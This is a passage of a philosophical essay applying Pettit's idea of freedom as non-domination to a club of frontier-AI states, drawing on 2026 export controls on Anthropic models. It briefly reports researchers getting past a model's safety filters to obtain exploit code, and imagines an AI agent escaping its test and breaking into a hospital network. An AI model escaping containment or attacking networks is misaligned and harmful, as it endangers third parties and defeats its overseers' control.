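# Non-domination as a minimum requirement for a club of frontier AI states

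## What does it mean to be dominated by someone who leaves you alone?

Freedom as non-domination is the idea that a person or a people is politically free when nobody else holds unchecked power to interfere in their choices. It has its roots in a tradition that runs from the Roman republic through the Italian city-states to the English and American revolutions. Its present-day defenders are called republicans or neo-republicans (no connection with the American party), and the philosopher Philip Pettit has done more than anyone to develop it. Republicans use it to judge the power that masters, employers and governments have over individuals, and the power that states have over one another. It is therefore relevant to a group of states that alone held the most capable AI systems, since such a group might leave everyone else in peace while having the means to interfere.

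The standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The law allows the master to whip the slave or lock him up whenever he likes, but this master never does, because he is fond of the slave or perhaps just lazy. So the slave gets up when he wants, goes where he wants and says what he thinks.

The dominant view among English-speaking philosophers is probably that freedom means non-interference, so people are free to the extent that others do not get in the way of their choices. These philosophers trace the view to Hobbes, Bentham and Mill. It implies that a slave whose master leaves him alone is free to a considerable degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* lists some odd consequences. A kindly master's slave counts as freer than a cruel master's slave, and a slave who learns when to flatter his master and when to keep out of sight becomes freer as his flattery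 improves. Republicans accept that this slave is better off but deny that he is any freer, because his master can still do to him exactly what he could do on the first day. Frederick Douglass, who had been a slave, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

Isaiah Berlin, whose lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* gave the modern debate its vocabulary, compared options to doors. He held that a choice is free only if every door is open, including the ones you don't want to go through. He argued, convincingly, that if the unwanted doors didn't count, a prisoner could free himself by coming to like prison. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, accepts this but adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of the open doors whenever he likes, so that you go through the one you want only because he lets you. Berlin would call this choice free as long as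 the doors stay open, but Pettit calls it unfree from the start, because the doorkeeper's will ultimately decides. The flattering slave is much like Berlin's contented prisoner. The prisoner changes his own wishes and the slave tries to change his master's, but both remain in someone else's power.

### Control with and without interference

Pettit uses "interference" in a fairly exact sense. It is something that one agent does intentionally to the options of another. The agent may remove an option. He may attach a penalty to it, so that doing X turns into the different and worse option of doing X and paying for it. Or he may misrepresent it, by lying, by manipulation or by bluffing a threat. A storm that closes a road interferes with nobody. Nor does an ordinary offer, because someone who promises a reward for X leaves X as it was and adds a further option, X with the reward, which the other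 party can turn down. (If the other party cannot turn it down, Pettit treats the offer like a penalty, however welcome it may be.)

In a 2010 article, *A Republican Law of Peoples*, Pettit says that A controls B's choice to the extent that A raises the probability that B will choose as A wishes. He identifies three ways of doing this that amount to domination, or what he calls "alien control": interference, invigilation and intimidation.

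Suppose a landlord wants his tenant to stay away from a tenants' meeting, and there is a 70 per cent chance that she would stay at home anyway. He might interfere by telling her that her rent will go up if she attends. Or he might invigilate, as a supervisor does in an exam, by watching silently and stepping in only if she sets out for the meeting. If he would manage to stop her nine times in ten, the probability that she stays at home rises to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 97 per cent, though on most evenings he only watches. Intimidation takes even less effort, because the tenant realises that he would step in, expects trouble, and decides not to go. An observer who counted acts of interference would find few under invigilation and none under intimidation, even though the landlord gets what he wants in both cases.

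Not all influence is domination. Giving someone reasons is a harmless kind of control, provided the reasons are honest and no threat backs them. The landlord might truthfully tell the tenant that these meetings are dull and achieve nothing. That may also make her more likely to stay at home, but she can ignore the advice, and her options are unchanged.

Interference can be harmless too, when the person who suffers it controls it. Pettit's example is Ulysses, who ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast while the ship passed the Sirens and to ignore him if he begged for release. The sailors interfere with him, but they are not his masters, because they are following his instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Pettit's more domestic version, in which Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice, however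 much she pleads. Bob can keep Andrea from her alcohol tonight, but she set up the arrangement and can end it tomorrow.

Domination therefore depends on whether the power to interfere is checked. Republicans traditionally called unchecked power "arbitrary", which people have misread as meaning random or unjust. A master's power over a slave is just as arbitrary when the slave has learned to predict him very well. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, insists that the term is descriptive, so calling a power arbitrary means that little constrains its use, whether that use is good or bad. If the term included a moral judgement, "freedom" would become another name for whatever the speaker thinks just.

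Republicans disagree about what has to check the power. Some say it is enough that rules, procedures or goals known to everyone concerned reliably control it. Others, including Pettit, say that the people exposed to the power must themselves control it, directly or indirectly, as Andrea controls Bob. A foreign governor bound by published rules he could not escape might satisfy the rule-based account even if the population had no say in the rules, but he would fail the democratic one.

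His recent definitions no longer mention probability. In *Domination and Subordination*, a person is dominated in a choice if another agent simply has the power to interfere in it "at will, or more or less at will". This changes more than the wording, because it settles a case that the older formula handles awkwardly.

A very kind master might have no wishes at all about what his slave does. Read literally, the formula does not cover him, because he has no preferred choice whose probability he could raise. On the newer definition he still dominates the slave, because he could interfere if he ever came to want to. Pettit calls this "standby" control, as opposed to active control.

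The newer paper adds that people can be dominated without knowing it. Someone who finds out years later that an official could have ruined her at any moment learns that she was less free than she thought. But the dominating party must know that he has the means to interfere, because he cannot use them otherwise. Pettit concludes that a man without this knowledge has the materials of a power but not yet the power.

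Critics going back to William Paley in 1785 have suspected that all this is a roundabout way of talking about security. What is wrong with having a master, they say, is that he might interfere, and a person whom nobody is at all likely to interfere with has everything worth having. The republican reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that there are two ways to make interference unlikely. You can improve the master's character, or you can make him less of a master, and only the latter makes the slave freer. This does show that the two ideals call for different reforms. It will not move a critic who cares only about how much interference to expect, since for him a reliably gentle master is as good as a powerless one. The disagreement comes down to whether it is bad in itself to depend on someone's goodwill, and the example of the kindly master is the main evidence that it is.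 (Republicans need not say that non-interference is worthless. Few people would want to live in a town where perfectly regular and well-controlled rules governed the smallest details of their day.)

The philosopher Niko Kolodny has a different worry, that republicans object to mere possibilities. If you are unfree whenever someone could encroach on you, however firmly he restrains himself, then your complaint seems to be about a counterfactual world rather than the actual one. Pettit answers by distinguishing what an agent is able to do from what might come about. The master can whip the slave this afternoon, and that is a fact about the actual world, just as it is a fact about a parked car that it can do a hundred miles an hour. A neighbour might one day grow rich, buy up your debts and have you at his mercy, but he does not dominate you now. How much reason you have to worry about him depends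 on how likely he is to gain that power, whereas the slave has reason to object to the master's power however unlikely the master is to use it. The distinction seems right to me, though it is much clearer for the master than for someone who could acquire such power within a week.

Republicans ask for protection in the basic liberties, not against every power of interference in every choice, which nobody could have. The basic liberties are the choices that matter for a decent life in a given society and that everyone can exercise at the same time: speech, association, religion, work, where to live, and the use of one's property. The freedom to push other people around is excluded because not everyone could have it at once. Under Pettit's eyeball test, people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without anyone's power of interference giving them good reason for fear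 or deference. Because the test is about good reason, the result is the same even if a timid person flinches from someone who can do nothing to her, or a brave slave stares his master down. The protection need not come entirely from the law. Pettit allows that social norms, or the prospect of being shunned, may be enough to hold back the rich and powerful in some cases, and that trivial penalties may not matter.

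### From persons to peoples

A benevolent colonial government could make and enforce laws that protect the inhabitants from one another, so that employers cannot bully workers, husbands cannot bully wives, and everyone passes the eyeball test with their neighbours. But the inhabitants have no control over the government. Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, says that these people have escaped private domination, by other individuals and associations, but still suffer public domination, by the state that rules them. Like the kindly master, the government treats them well because it is well disposed, and nothing would stop it if it chose to treat them badly.

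Colonial cases also show how far apart the two conceptions of freedom are. Suppose an imperial power hardly ever interferes in its colony, which then wins independence and elects a government that passes many laws. If freedom is non-interference, the former subjects have lost freedom by becoming independent. In the eighteenth century, defenders of British rule in America said that the colonists had no special grievance, since Westminster's laws interfered with people in Britain just as much, as Pettit recalls in the Groupe d'études géopolitiques interview *What Is Republicanism?* (2024). Republicans answered that the Americans, unlike the British, were subject to the laws of a foreign government. Joseph Priestley objected even to light taxes, because a parliament that could compel the Americans to pay one penny could compel them to pay "the last penny they have".

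For Pettit, a state avoids public domination when its citizens control it. They do so by together imposing terms on the government, in the form of common standards that have emerged from long argument, and officials who defy those standards meet opposition and lose their posts. This doesn't require that each citizen get the laws she wants, which is impossible, or that the majority does, which would leave a permanent minority under an alien will. Pettit's measure of this control is the tough-luck test. If the government decides to build a prison in your neighbourhood or brings in a tax that hits your line of business, and you can reasonably put this down to bad luck, as you might a flood, the state does not dominate you. It fails the test if you have reason to see a hostile or indifferent will behind the decision. Pettit concedes that even the best existing states fall somewhat short.

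Pettit uses "people" to mean the individuals whom a state rules and in whose name it claims to speak. They need not share a language or an ethnicity. When they control their state, its actions count as theirs, so the people can make treaties, set policies and face options much as a person can. Outsiders can therefore dominate a people. A stronger state might invade, impose sanctions that attach a heavy penalty to an option, or threaten to keep the weaker state out of an important forum. Pettit's list of possible dominators also includes multinational corporations, transnational churches, terrorist networks and bodies that states set up by treaty, such as the International Monetary Fund. As with persons, an outsider that has the power to interfere with a people dominates it, even if it never uses that power.

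A slave's freedom matters because he is a human being, but a state is an organisation, and Pettit says outright that he sees nothing bad in the domination of a corporate body as such. He objects to the domination of a state because of its effect on the citizens, who are free of public domination only if they control the state that rules them. If an outsider can prevent that state from adopting certain laws, the citizens do not control it within that range, however good their elections are. A citizen of a well-run democracy at the mercy of a stronger power is therefore not fully free, even if that power never gives an order, because it can constrain her through her own government.

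Not every outside constraint is domination. A state that signs a treaty has endorsed its limits, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. A state is closer to the slave when it neither endorses a limit nor can contest it. The argument also assumes that citizens have some control to lose, which is clearer in a democracy than in a dictatorship.

Under Pettit's straight-talk test, peoples are free in relation to one another when their representatives can speak frankly, without any having to adopt the tone of a supplicant or being entitled to that of a master. They can still bargain hard. As with individuals, the protection covers a limited set of choices that every people can exercise at once, which Pettit calls sovereign liberties. He admits that the test is less vivid than the eyeball test. It is surely also harder to apply, because diplomats are expected to be polite and a small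 state's courtesy may come from fear or from good manners. As before, the result depends on whether the state's representatives have good reason to be afraid.

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Here, a club is a group of states that holds frontier AI, or the right to build it, and decides the terms on which others get access. An excluded people is one whose state is outside the club and has no share in its decisions. Pettit's own examples of outside dominators are states, churches, corporations and treaty bodies, so asking whether such a club dominates the peoples it excludes applies his idea to a new case.

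## What clubs of frontier AI states exist, and what can they do to outsiders?

As of December 2026, no club of this kind exists. The states best placed to form one are the United States and China, which are rivals. The research firm Epoch AI estimates that the two control roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure (cited in Nolan 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Each leads its own grouping, and they have begun talking to each other about AI accidents. None of these arrangements limits the right to build frontier AI to its members.

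The United States launched its grouping, Pax Silica, in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel, to secure the supply chains on which AI depends. According to an editorial in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Pax Silica now has 26 signatories and is a political declaration with no binding force. On 15 November 2026 the State Department released a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. Ten participants signed it: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. According to the American broadcaster VOA (2026), the declaration calls for coordinated action against economic coercion and supply chain disruptions. The signatories say they will work together to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and their framework also covers the ports, energy systems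 and networks that the supply chain needs.

The State Department says Pax Silica is meant to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers who could exploit it to pressure a country. Republican theorists would recognise the complaint, since it concerns what a supplier could do and not only what it has done. The department also said it did not want to isolate any one country. But Nolan describes countering Chinese AI development as the alliance's explicit aim, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded to the new declaration by objecting to closed and exclusive groupings.

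Pax Silica is far from a club in the sense used here. Its members promise to guard a supply chain, which gives them no evident say over who may use American models. Some members are also open to working with China on AI. Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety within days of signing the San Francisco Declaration, and Singapore wants systems that work with both American and Chinese AI. The members depend on China for refined minerals, too. The Standard cites International Energy Agency data showing that China is the dominant refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 per cent.

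China launched its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to an editorial in The Standard, it had 29 founding members and soon grew to 37. Most are from the Global South, and the members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam. Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica. WAICO's slogan is "AI for All", and it presents itself as a way to prevent Western companies from monopolising AI. But an organisation can promise to share AI and still control the terms. The editorial gives little evidence of how WAICO makes decisions.

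The two leading powers, the United States and China, have also started to talk directly about AI. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI) and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, said it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. According to VOA, the incident channel was still not operating in mid-November.

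Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. He added that their competition for AI supremacy would not affect this agreement (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). The agreement concerns how the two rivals treat each other. It does not settle what third countries may buy or build, or whether rivals could jointly dominate outsiders.

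### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, published a plan for something much closer to a club. *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that AI will soon be the main source of any nation's military and economic power. Amodei imagines a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with ten million working on military strategy, another ten million on drones, and so on. He suggests that a country even three years behind such a power might be like medieval swordsmen fighting Marines from the Second World War.

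He therefore wants democracies to form a coalition that other countries will increasingly want to join and find it harder to stay out of. Its members would freely share chips and the machines that make them, and coordinate their rules on AI risks. They would also defend one another, spread AI's economic benefits among themselves and reject AI-powered repression. Each state would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and then admit others willing to meet its standards, ideally until it included the whole world. If some regimes remained committed to repression, the coalition would enable democracies to "contain and outcompete" them.

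The essay is not quite consistent about whom the coalition would deny supplies to. It first says the coalition would withhold the supply chain from "those outside it", and later that it would withhold chips from "adversaries". The difference matters a great deal to a country like Brazil, which is outside any such coalition but is nobody's adversary. Under either wording, the coalition would deny supplies to outsiders but would not forbid them to build frontier AI.

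Under Pettit's definition of interference, a coalition like this, or the states that lead today, could interfere with outsiders in four ways. The leading states could withdraw access to their models, withhold chips, use superior cyber capability to break into foreign systems, and act against other countries' own AI projects. The evidence is by far the best for the power to withdraw access, because the United States used it in June.

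### Withdrawing access: the suspension of June 2026

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 the company gave an early version to a limited group of organisations to use for defence, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released two new models that shared the same underlying system. A small number of Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while the general public received Fable 5, which had filters to block dangerous requests.

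At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the American government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), from the law firm Spencer Fane, says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone and kept its other models running.

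(Fried, in *Who Governs the Machine?*, places the order within a day of the release. Anthropic's own dates make it three days.)

The Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export something. According to Just Security, the department had fairly regularly sent such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, identifies the AI case as the first time anyone had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

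The two sides still disagree about whether there was a good reason for the order. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's filters and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that this enabled the operation of a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. If this is right, the order took a tool away from a great many people without removing the danger, but Anthropic ran the tests and has an interest in the result.

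European politicians reacted at once. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls another country's infrastructure can unplug it. Al Carns, a British MP, said that British hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. In *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council saw the suspension as the "kill switch" that people had warned about, and cited two earlier cases. Adobe had suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019 after an American executive order, and Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, had lost access to American digital services after the United States sanctioned him.

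Governments then tried to get access back. Downing Street asked the White House to exempt the United Kingdom and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The European Union also had to negotiate with the White House. The Next Web lists NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among the bodies that lost access, though it also reports that ENISA's access to Mythos was still under discussion a few days earlier. Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission protested that Europe was an economic opportunity and "not a security risk", according to China Daily's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026). The Decoder reports that the Commission also insisted that such measures must not discriminate.

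A single state decided who could use Fable 5 in June. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Israel and India were all participants in Pax Silica by then, but membership did not exempt their citizens from the restrictions.

At the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, President Macron called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction. He said he had made a forceful plea to the Americans not to keep the best AI to themselves (Newsday, 2026). The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that might let selected countries or companies bypass the restrictions. Macron's main argument, as reported in Internazionale's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026), was that nobody would buy American AI if it might be switched off at any moment.

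Pettit's straight-talk test gives a mixed result here. Macron had to plead for something France had been using the week before, which in some respects made him a supplicant. But he also criticised the decision openly, threatened American companies with lost business and promised more money for French AI. Countries with smaller markets and no AI company of their own would have found it harder to speak that way.

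The government lifted its controls in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that there were around 100 of them. Anthropic says the organisations that had regained access by 30 June were American. The Commerce Department withdrew its controls on both models that day, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

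It had also promised the American government early access to future models, prompt warnings about serious misuse, and computing power for official tests. It made no comparable promises to other governments. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick said that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

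The government kept the power to issue such orders after it lifted this one. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a congressional committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026). OpenAI had already acted on a similar conclusion on 26 June, when it limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to government-approved partners after a request from the administration. Customers abroad had to wait, although no public order required OpenAI to exclude them.

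### What the suspension took from foreigners, and from Americans

An outside people that loses access to a model can no longer use it in its hospitals, laboratories, companies or cyber defences. A state that can cut off access could also use that power to penalise almost any policy. For example, an American president could threaten to end a government's access if it taxed American technology companies. The record of June contains no such threat, but Lutnick's letter, which took effect within hours, gave the American government a tested way to carry one out.

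It is less certain how much Europeans lost in those 18 days. They could still use Anthropic's older models and those of its competitors, and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Wachter, an Oxford professor whom Nolan interviewed, asked whether closing a gap of a few percentage points would be worth an expensive race. She also said that Europeans had always known they depended on American technology but had never really felt it. On the republican view, the power over them was as great on 11 June, when they only knew about it, as it was two days later. But the damage from using that power would depend on how far the withdrawn model was ahead of the alternatives and how heavily a country relied on it.

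Interference has to be intentional, so one might object that the Americans did not intend to deprive Europe of anything. *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis 2026) makes a good case that Europe was not their target. According to press reports, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, which would have affected Americans too. When that failed, they used export controls, which apply to foreigners, because no other legal tool was readily available. Christakis compares this with the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption but not its use at home. On his reading, the emphasis on nationality came from the choice of legal tool and is little evidence of the motive.

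That may well be right, but the suspension was no accident. The letter required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, so it was meant to remove their option of using the models, whether the ultimate purpose was to protect hospitals, punish Anthropic or restrain China. Christakis himself says that one government's decision was enough to withdraw the models from everyone.

Americans lost access to the models on the same evening as everyone else. If freedom means non-interference, users in Ohio and Lyon lost the same amount of it. On the republican view of freedom as non-domination, the comparison also depends on what each user could do about the decision.

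An American company could challenge the order in court, and Legion did so on 23 June. Legion makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. It called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable and existential" (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026) and asked the judge to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). Its legal argument was serious. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the regulation cited in Lutnick's letter covers military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, whereas the order covered foreigners in general. It is also unclear whether someone who types a question and reads the answer has received an export, because she never sees the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or its code. Rozenshtein thinks a legal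 framework for the order is at least plausible, but he also doubts whether remote use is an export.

Americans also had representatives who could question officials. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, including what evidence he had relied on, whether other companies' models had the same capability, and who would decide when to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July members of both parties questioned Kessler in person.

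By Pettit's standard, all this gave American citizens rather weak control over their government that month. Kessler testified that his bureau had not needed to consult other departments before sending the letter. The order ended through a negotiation between Anthropic and the government, and there is no sign that a court or Congress forced the outcome. But American citizens could sue their government, question its officials through their elected representatives, and vote against it. Citizens of France or Japan could press their own governments, which could then ask Washington for a favour. The only court case on the side of Legion's Canadian developers was their American employer's.

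### Withholding chips

Training a frontier model, or running one for a whole country, takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. Withholding them could deprive a people of the choice to build its own frontier system, or make building one much slower and more expensive. It could also limit what the country's scientists, companies and armed forces can do with existing models.

The United States openly uses its power over chip supply against China. Bessent said in November that the most advanced chip China could buy, even with a licence, was Nvidia's H200, which he called second-tier. On 16 November the Commerce Department imposed further limits, including on chips in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The Biden administration had gone further with a rule that capped chip exports country by country. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, saying that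 it stifled American innovation. A later administration could revive the rule and limit the computing power of countries that had done nothing to provoke the change.

The effects of the chip export controls are harder to judge. Amodei credits the controls with much of America's lead, but he leads a company that benefits from them. Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips, and that the country was probably many years behind. Yet models from the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the leading American ones in January 2025 despite the controls. For China, the controls therefore look more like a penalty on building frontier AI than the removal of that option. A country with no chip industry would have far fewer ways around them.

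Refusing to sell something is not always interference in Pettit's sense. A shopkeeper who closes early has merely stopped making an offer. Chip controls differ in two ways. They can stop willing sellers, as when American rules prevent a foreign data centre from renting its machines to a Chinese company. And a group of states may contain nearly everyone who could sell. Pax Silica includes Japan, which supplies vital chipmaking equipment, and South Korea, which dominates advanced memory. If all the suppliers agreed to refuse the same customer, as Amodei proposes for adversaries, the customer could not buy elsewhere. Pettit has not applied his definition this way himself, and a defender of the controls might answer that nobody has a prior claim to another country's chips.

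Europe is trying to reduce this exposure. On 3 June the European Commission presented plans that include tripling the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years, as part of an estimated €422 billion of investment over a decade. The Commission has not confirmed where the money will come from. The French AI and Digital Council warns that locating data centres in France would not stop the United States from switching off American services inside them.

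### Superior cyber capability

A state with much better tools for finding software flaws could read another government's messages, shut down its power supply or corrupt its records, or threaten to do so. It could interfere with nearly any choice that depends on working computers, including how a country runs its elections and what it tells its allies in confidence before a negotiation. Reading those messages may not immediately remove any of the country's options, but it leaves the intruder well placed to remove them whenever it chooses.

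The evidence that such tools exist is fairly good. Anthropic claimed in June that Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Companies have reasons to exaggerate what their products can do, but the American government took the capability seriously. Its signals intelligence agency, the NSA, was using the latest Mythos build when the order arrived. The evidence that a state has used a frontier model against a foreign people is much weaker. Bessent, who is not a neutral source, says people are using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks.

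The advantage may not last either. Nextgov reported in July that downloadable Chinese models were beginning to show cyber capabilities similar to those of the main American companies' models. A defender who has downloaded such a model doesn't need anyone's permission to keep using it, which limits both this power and the power to withdraw access. But while a gap exists, the two powers reinforce each other, because a government that loses its best defensive tool becomes easier to attack, including by the government that took it away. Christakis notes the strange result of the ban in June, which covered a French or British expert protecting a hospital but not an American criminal.

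### Acting against outsiders' own projects

The most severe power would be to stop another country from building frontier AI at all. A group of states might sanction a country that tried, demand to inspect its data centres, or sabotage them. The country would then lose the option of becoming independent, which is the most obvious way to escape the other three powers.

Pax Silica, WAICO and the US-China dialogue do not claim any right to inspect or attack outsiders' data centres. The San Francisco Declaration's promises about theft and smuggling protect the signatories' own technology. Amodei's proposed coalition comes closest, because it would deny chips to adversaries and try to contain repressive regimes, but his essay does not mention inspecting or attacking anyone's data centres.

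However, a state can have the power without a recognised right to use it. A cyber capability that can disable a bank might also disable a data centre, and a country that buys its chips abroad is vulnerable to an embargo. No state has shown that it could reliably stop a determined foreign project by these means, and it seems doubtful that any could do so against China. A small country with one large data centre and imported chips would be more vulnerable.

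### Accidents

AI systems could also harm foreigners without anyone intending it. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself), and the agent escapes from the test and breaks into a hospital network in Portugal. The hospital might suffer more than it would from a deliberate threat. But nobody meant to take an option away from the Portuguese, so on Pettit's definition nobody has interfered with them. The breach shows that Portugal is vulnerable, but not that the United States dominates it.

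Better testing, compensation, quick warnings and the incident channel between Washington and Beijing would help with accidents, but they would not stop a Commerce Secretary from sending another letter.

An accidental breach can still lead to domination. Pettit requires that the dominating party know it has the means to interfere. If American officials studied the breach and learned how to repeat it at will, they would meet this condition, and Portugal could complain of domination even if they never used that power. A government could also attack deliberately and blame a runaway agent, so Portugal would have good reason to ask for the agent's logs.

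## Does a well-meaning club dominate outsiders it never interferes with?

Suppose that a club of frontier AI states forms and then behaves impeccably. It sells access to its models at fair prices, threatens nobody, and sincerely hopes that the countries outside it will do well. Republicans would say that it may dominate those countries all the same. Applied to such a club, their argument has four premises:

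1. The club is able to interfere in choices that an excluded people should be free to make.
2. The club knows that it has this ability and can act on it.
3. The excluded people can neither control how the club uses the ability nor stop the club from using it.
4. Anyone with a power like this over others dominates them, whether or not he ever uses it and however kind he is.

It follows that the club dominates the excluded people.

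The premise about ability is mostly factual, and whether it holds varies by country. The suspension of June 2026 is good evidence that the United States could withdraw a model from almost everyone, but a country that runs a capable model on its own machines has less to fear from that. The premise also depends on which choices a people should be free to make. These fairly clearly include setting its own taxes. They don't include invading a neighbour, so a club that could only prevent invasions would not dominate anybody.

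Knowledge is easy to show for a single state, but for several states one must also show that they can act together. Thomas Simpson has objected that if every possible coalition counts, coalitions dominate everyone all the time.

The premise about control can fail even when outsiders have no vote in the club. In his 2016 article, Pettit describes the extreme case, in which the stronger party can interfere without loss, difficulty or opposition. Few real powers can do that. A country that refined most of the club's minerals could retaliate severely if the club cut off the country's AI. This would probably reduce the club's domination without ending it, since domination comes in degrees and doesn't require total power, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on domination notes. A rule that the club adopted for itself and could drop next year would protect outsiders much less than control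 of the minerals would.

Philosophers mainly dispute the last premise, that the club's good intentions are irrelevant to whether it dominates anyone. Pettit defended something like it for states in his 2010 article, *A Republican Law of Peoples*. He rejects what he calls the "benevolent-despot solution", in which a kind great power protects weak states from strong ones, because the weak states would still live at the mercy of their protector. He takes the same view of a group of states filling that role together, so on his account a club of well-meaning states would be no better than a single well-meaning power.

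Forty countries might gladly accept the terms on which a club sold them AI, but their acceptance would affect domination only if they could withdraw it later and thereby change what the club was able to do to them. Scholars of international relations sometimes sort leading states into benevolent and coercive ones, partly by how much consent they enjoy. *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* draws on republican theory to question this distinction. A high level of consent can distract people from the coercive features of a "benevolent" power, and a power with a coercive reputation may enjoy more consent than its label suggests.

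The members of the club need not have done anything wrong. They may have taken the lead in AI simply because they had good universities and a lot of capital. In his 2026 paper, Pettit warns against the moralistic temptation to turn every complaint about domination into an indictment. Sometimes nobody is to blame, and the complaint goes to whoever can put things right. With a well-meaning club, that would often be the club itself.

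### A tax that the club never mentions

Pettit's 2010 measure, illustrated earlier with the landlord and his tenant, is the rise in the probability that the weaker party chooses what the stronger party wants. It applies to a club in the same way. All the figures in this example are invented.

A country outside the club is considering a tax on foreign AI services. The club would prefer that it didn't, since the tax would fall on companies from member states. If the club had no power over the country, the chance of the country declining the tax would be 0.40, because some of its ministers think the tax would make software more expensive for small firms. With the club's power, the chance is 0.65. The club's officials have made no threat or even mentioned the tax. But the finance minister remembers June 2026 and knows that the country's hospitals run on the club's models.

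The club's control over the decision is therefore 0.65 − 0.40, or 0.25. Among 100 countries in the same position, about 40 would decline the tax anyway, 35 would impose it despite the club, and 25 would decline it because of the club's power (assuming that the power does not provoke any country into taxing). So about 38 per cent of the countries without the tax (25 of 65) would have declined it because of the club's power. An outsider could not tell which 25 they were. Some of the ministers might not know either, because a nervous minister can easily persuade himself that the tax was a bad idea anyway.

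Pettit would call this intimidation, even though the club has made no threats.

The full 0.25 counts as alien control only if it comes from the club's power to interfere. Suppose economists in the member states had also published an honest study showing that such taxes do more harm than good, and the study accounted for 0.10 of the rise. Alien control would be 0.15, since honest advice does not count. In a real case it would be difficult to separate fear from persuasion. It would be even harder to find the 0.40, because nobody can observe how the country would have decided without the club. The country could therefore use the measure to explain its complaint, but seldom to prove it.

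The measure also depends on how brave the ministers are. Suppose they refuse to be frightened, so the chance that they decline the tax stays at 0.40, and the club would never step in to stop them. Then the club's control is zero, although it has the same means of hurting the country as before. Pettit's straight-talk test depends only on whether there is good reason for fear, so the ministers' bravery does not affect its result.

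### A club with no preference

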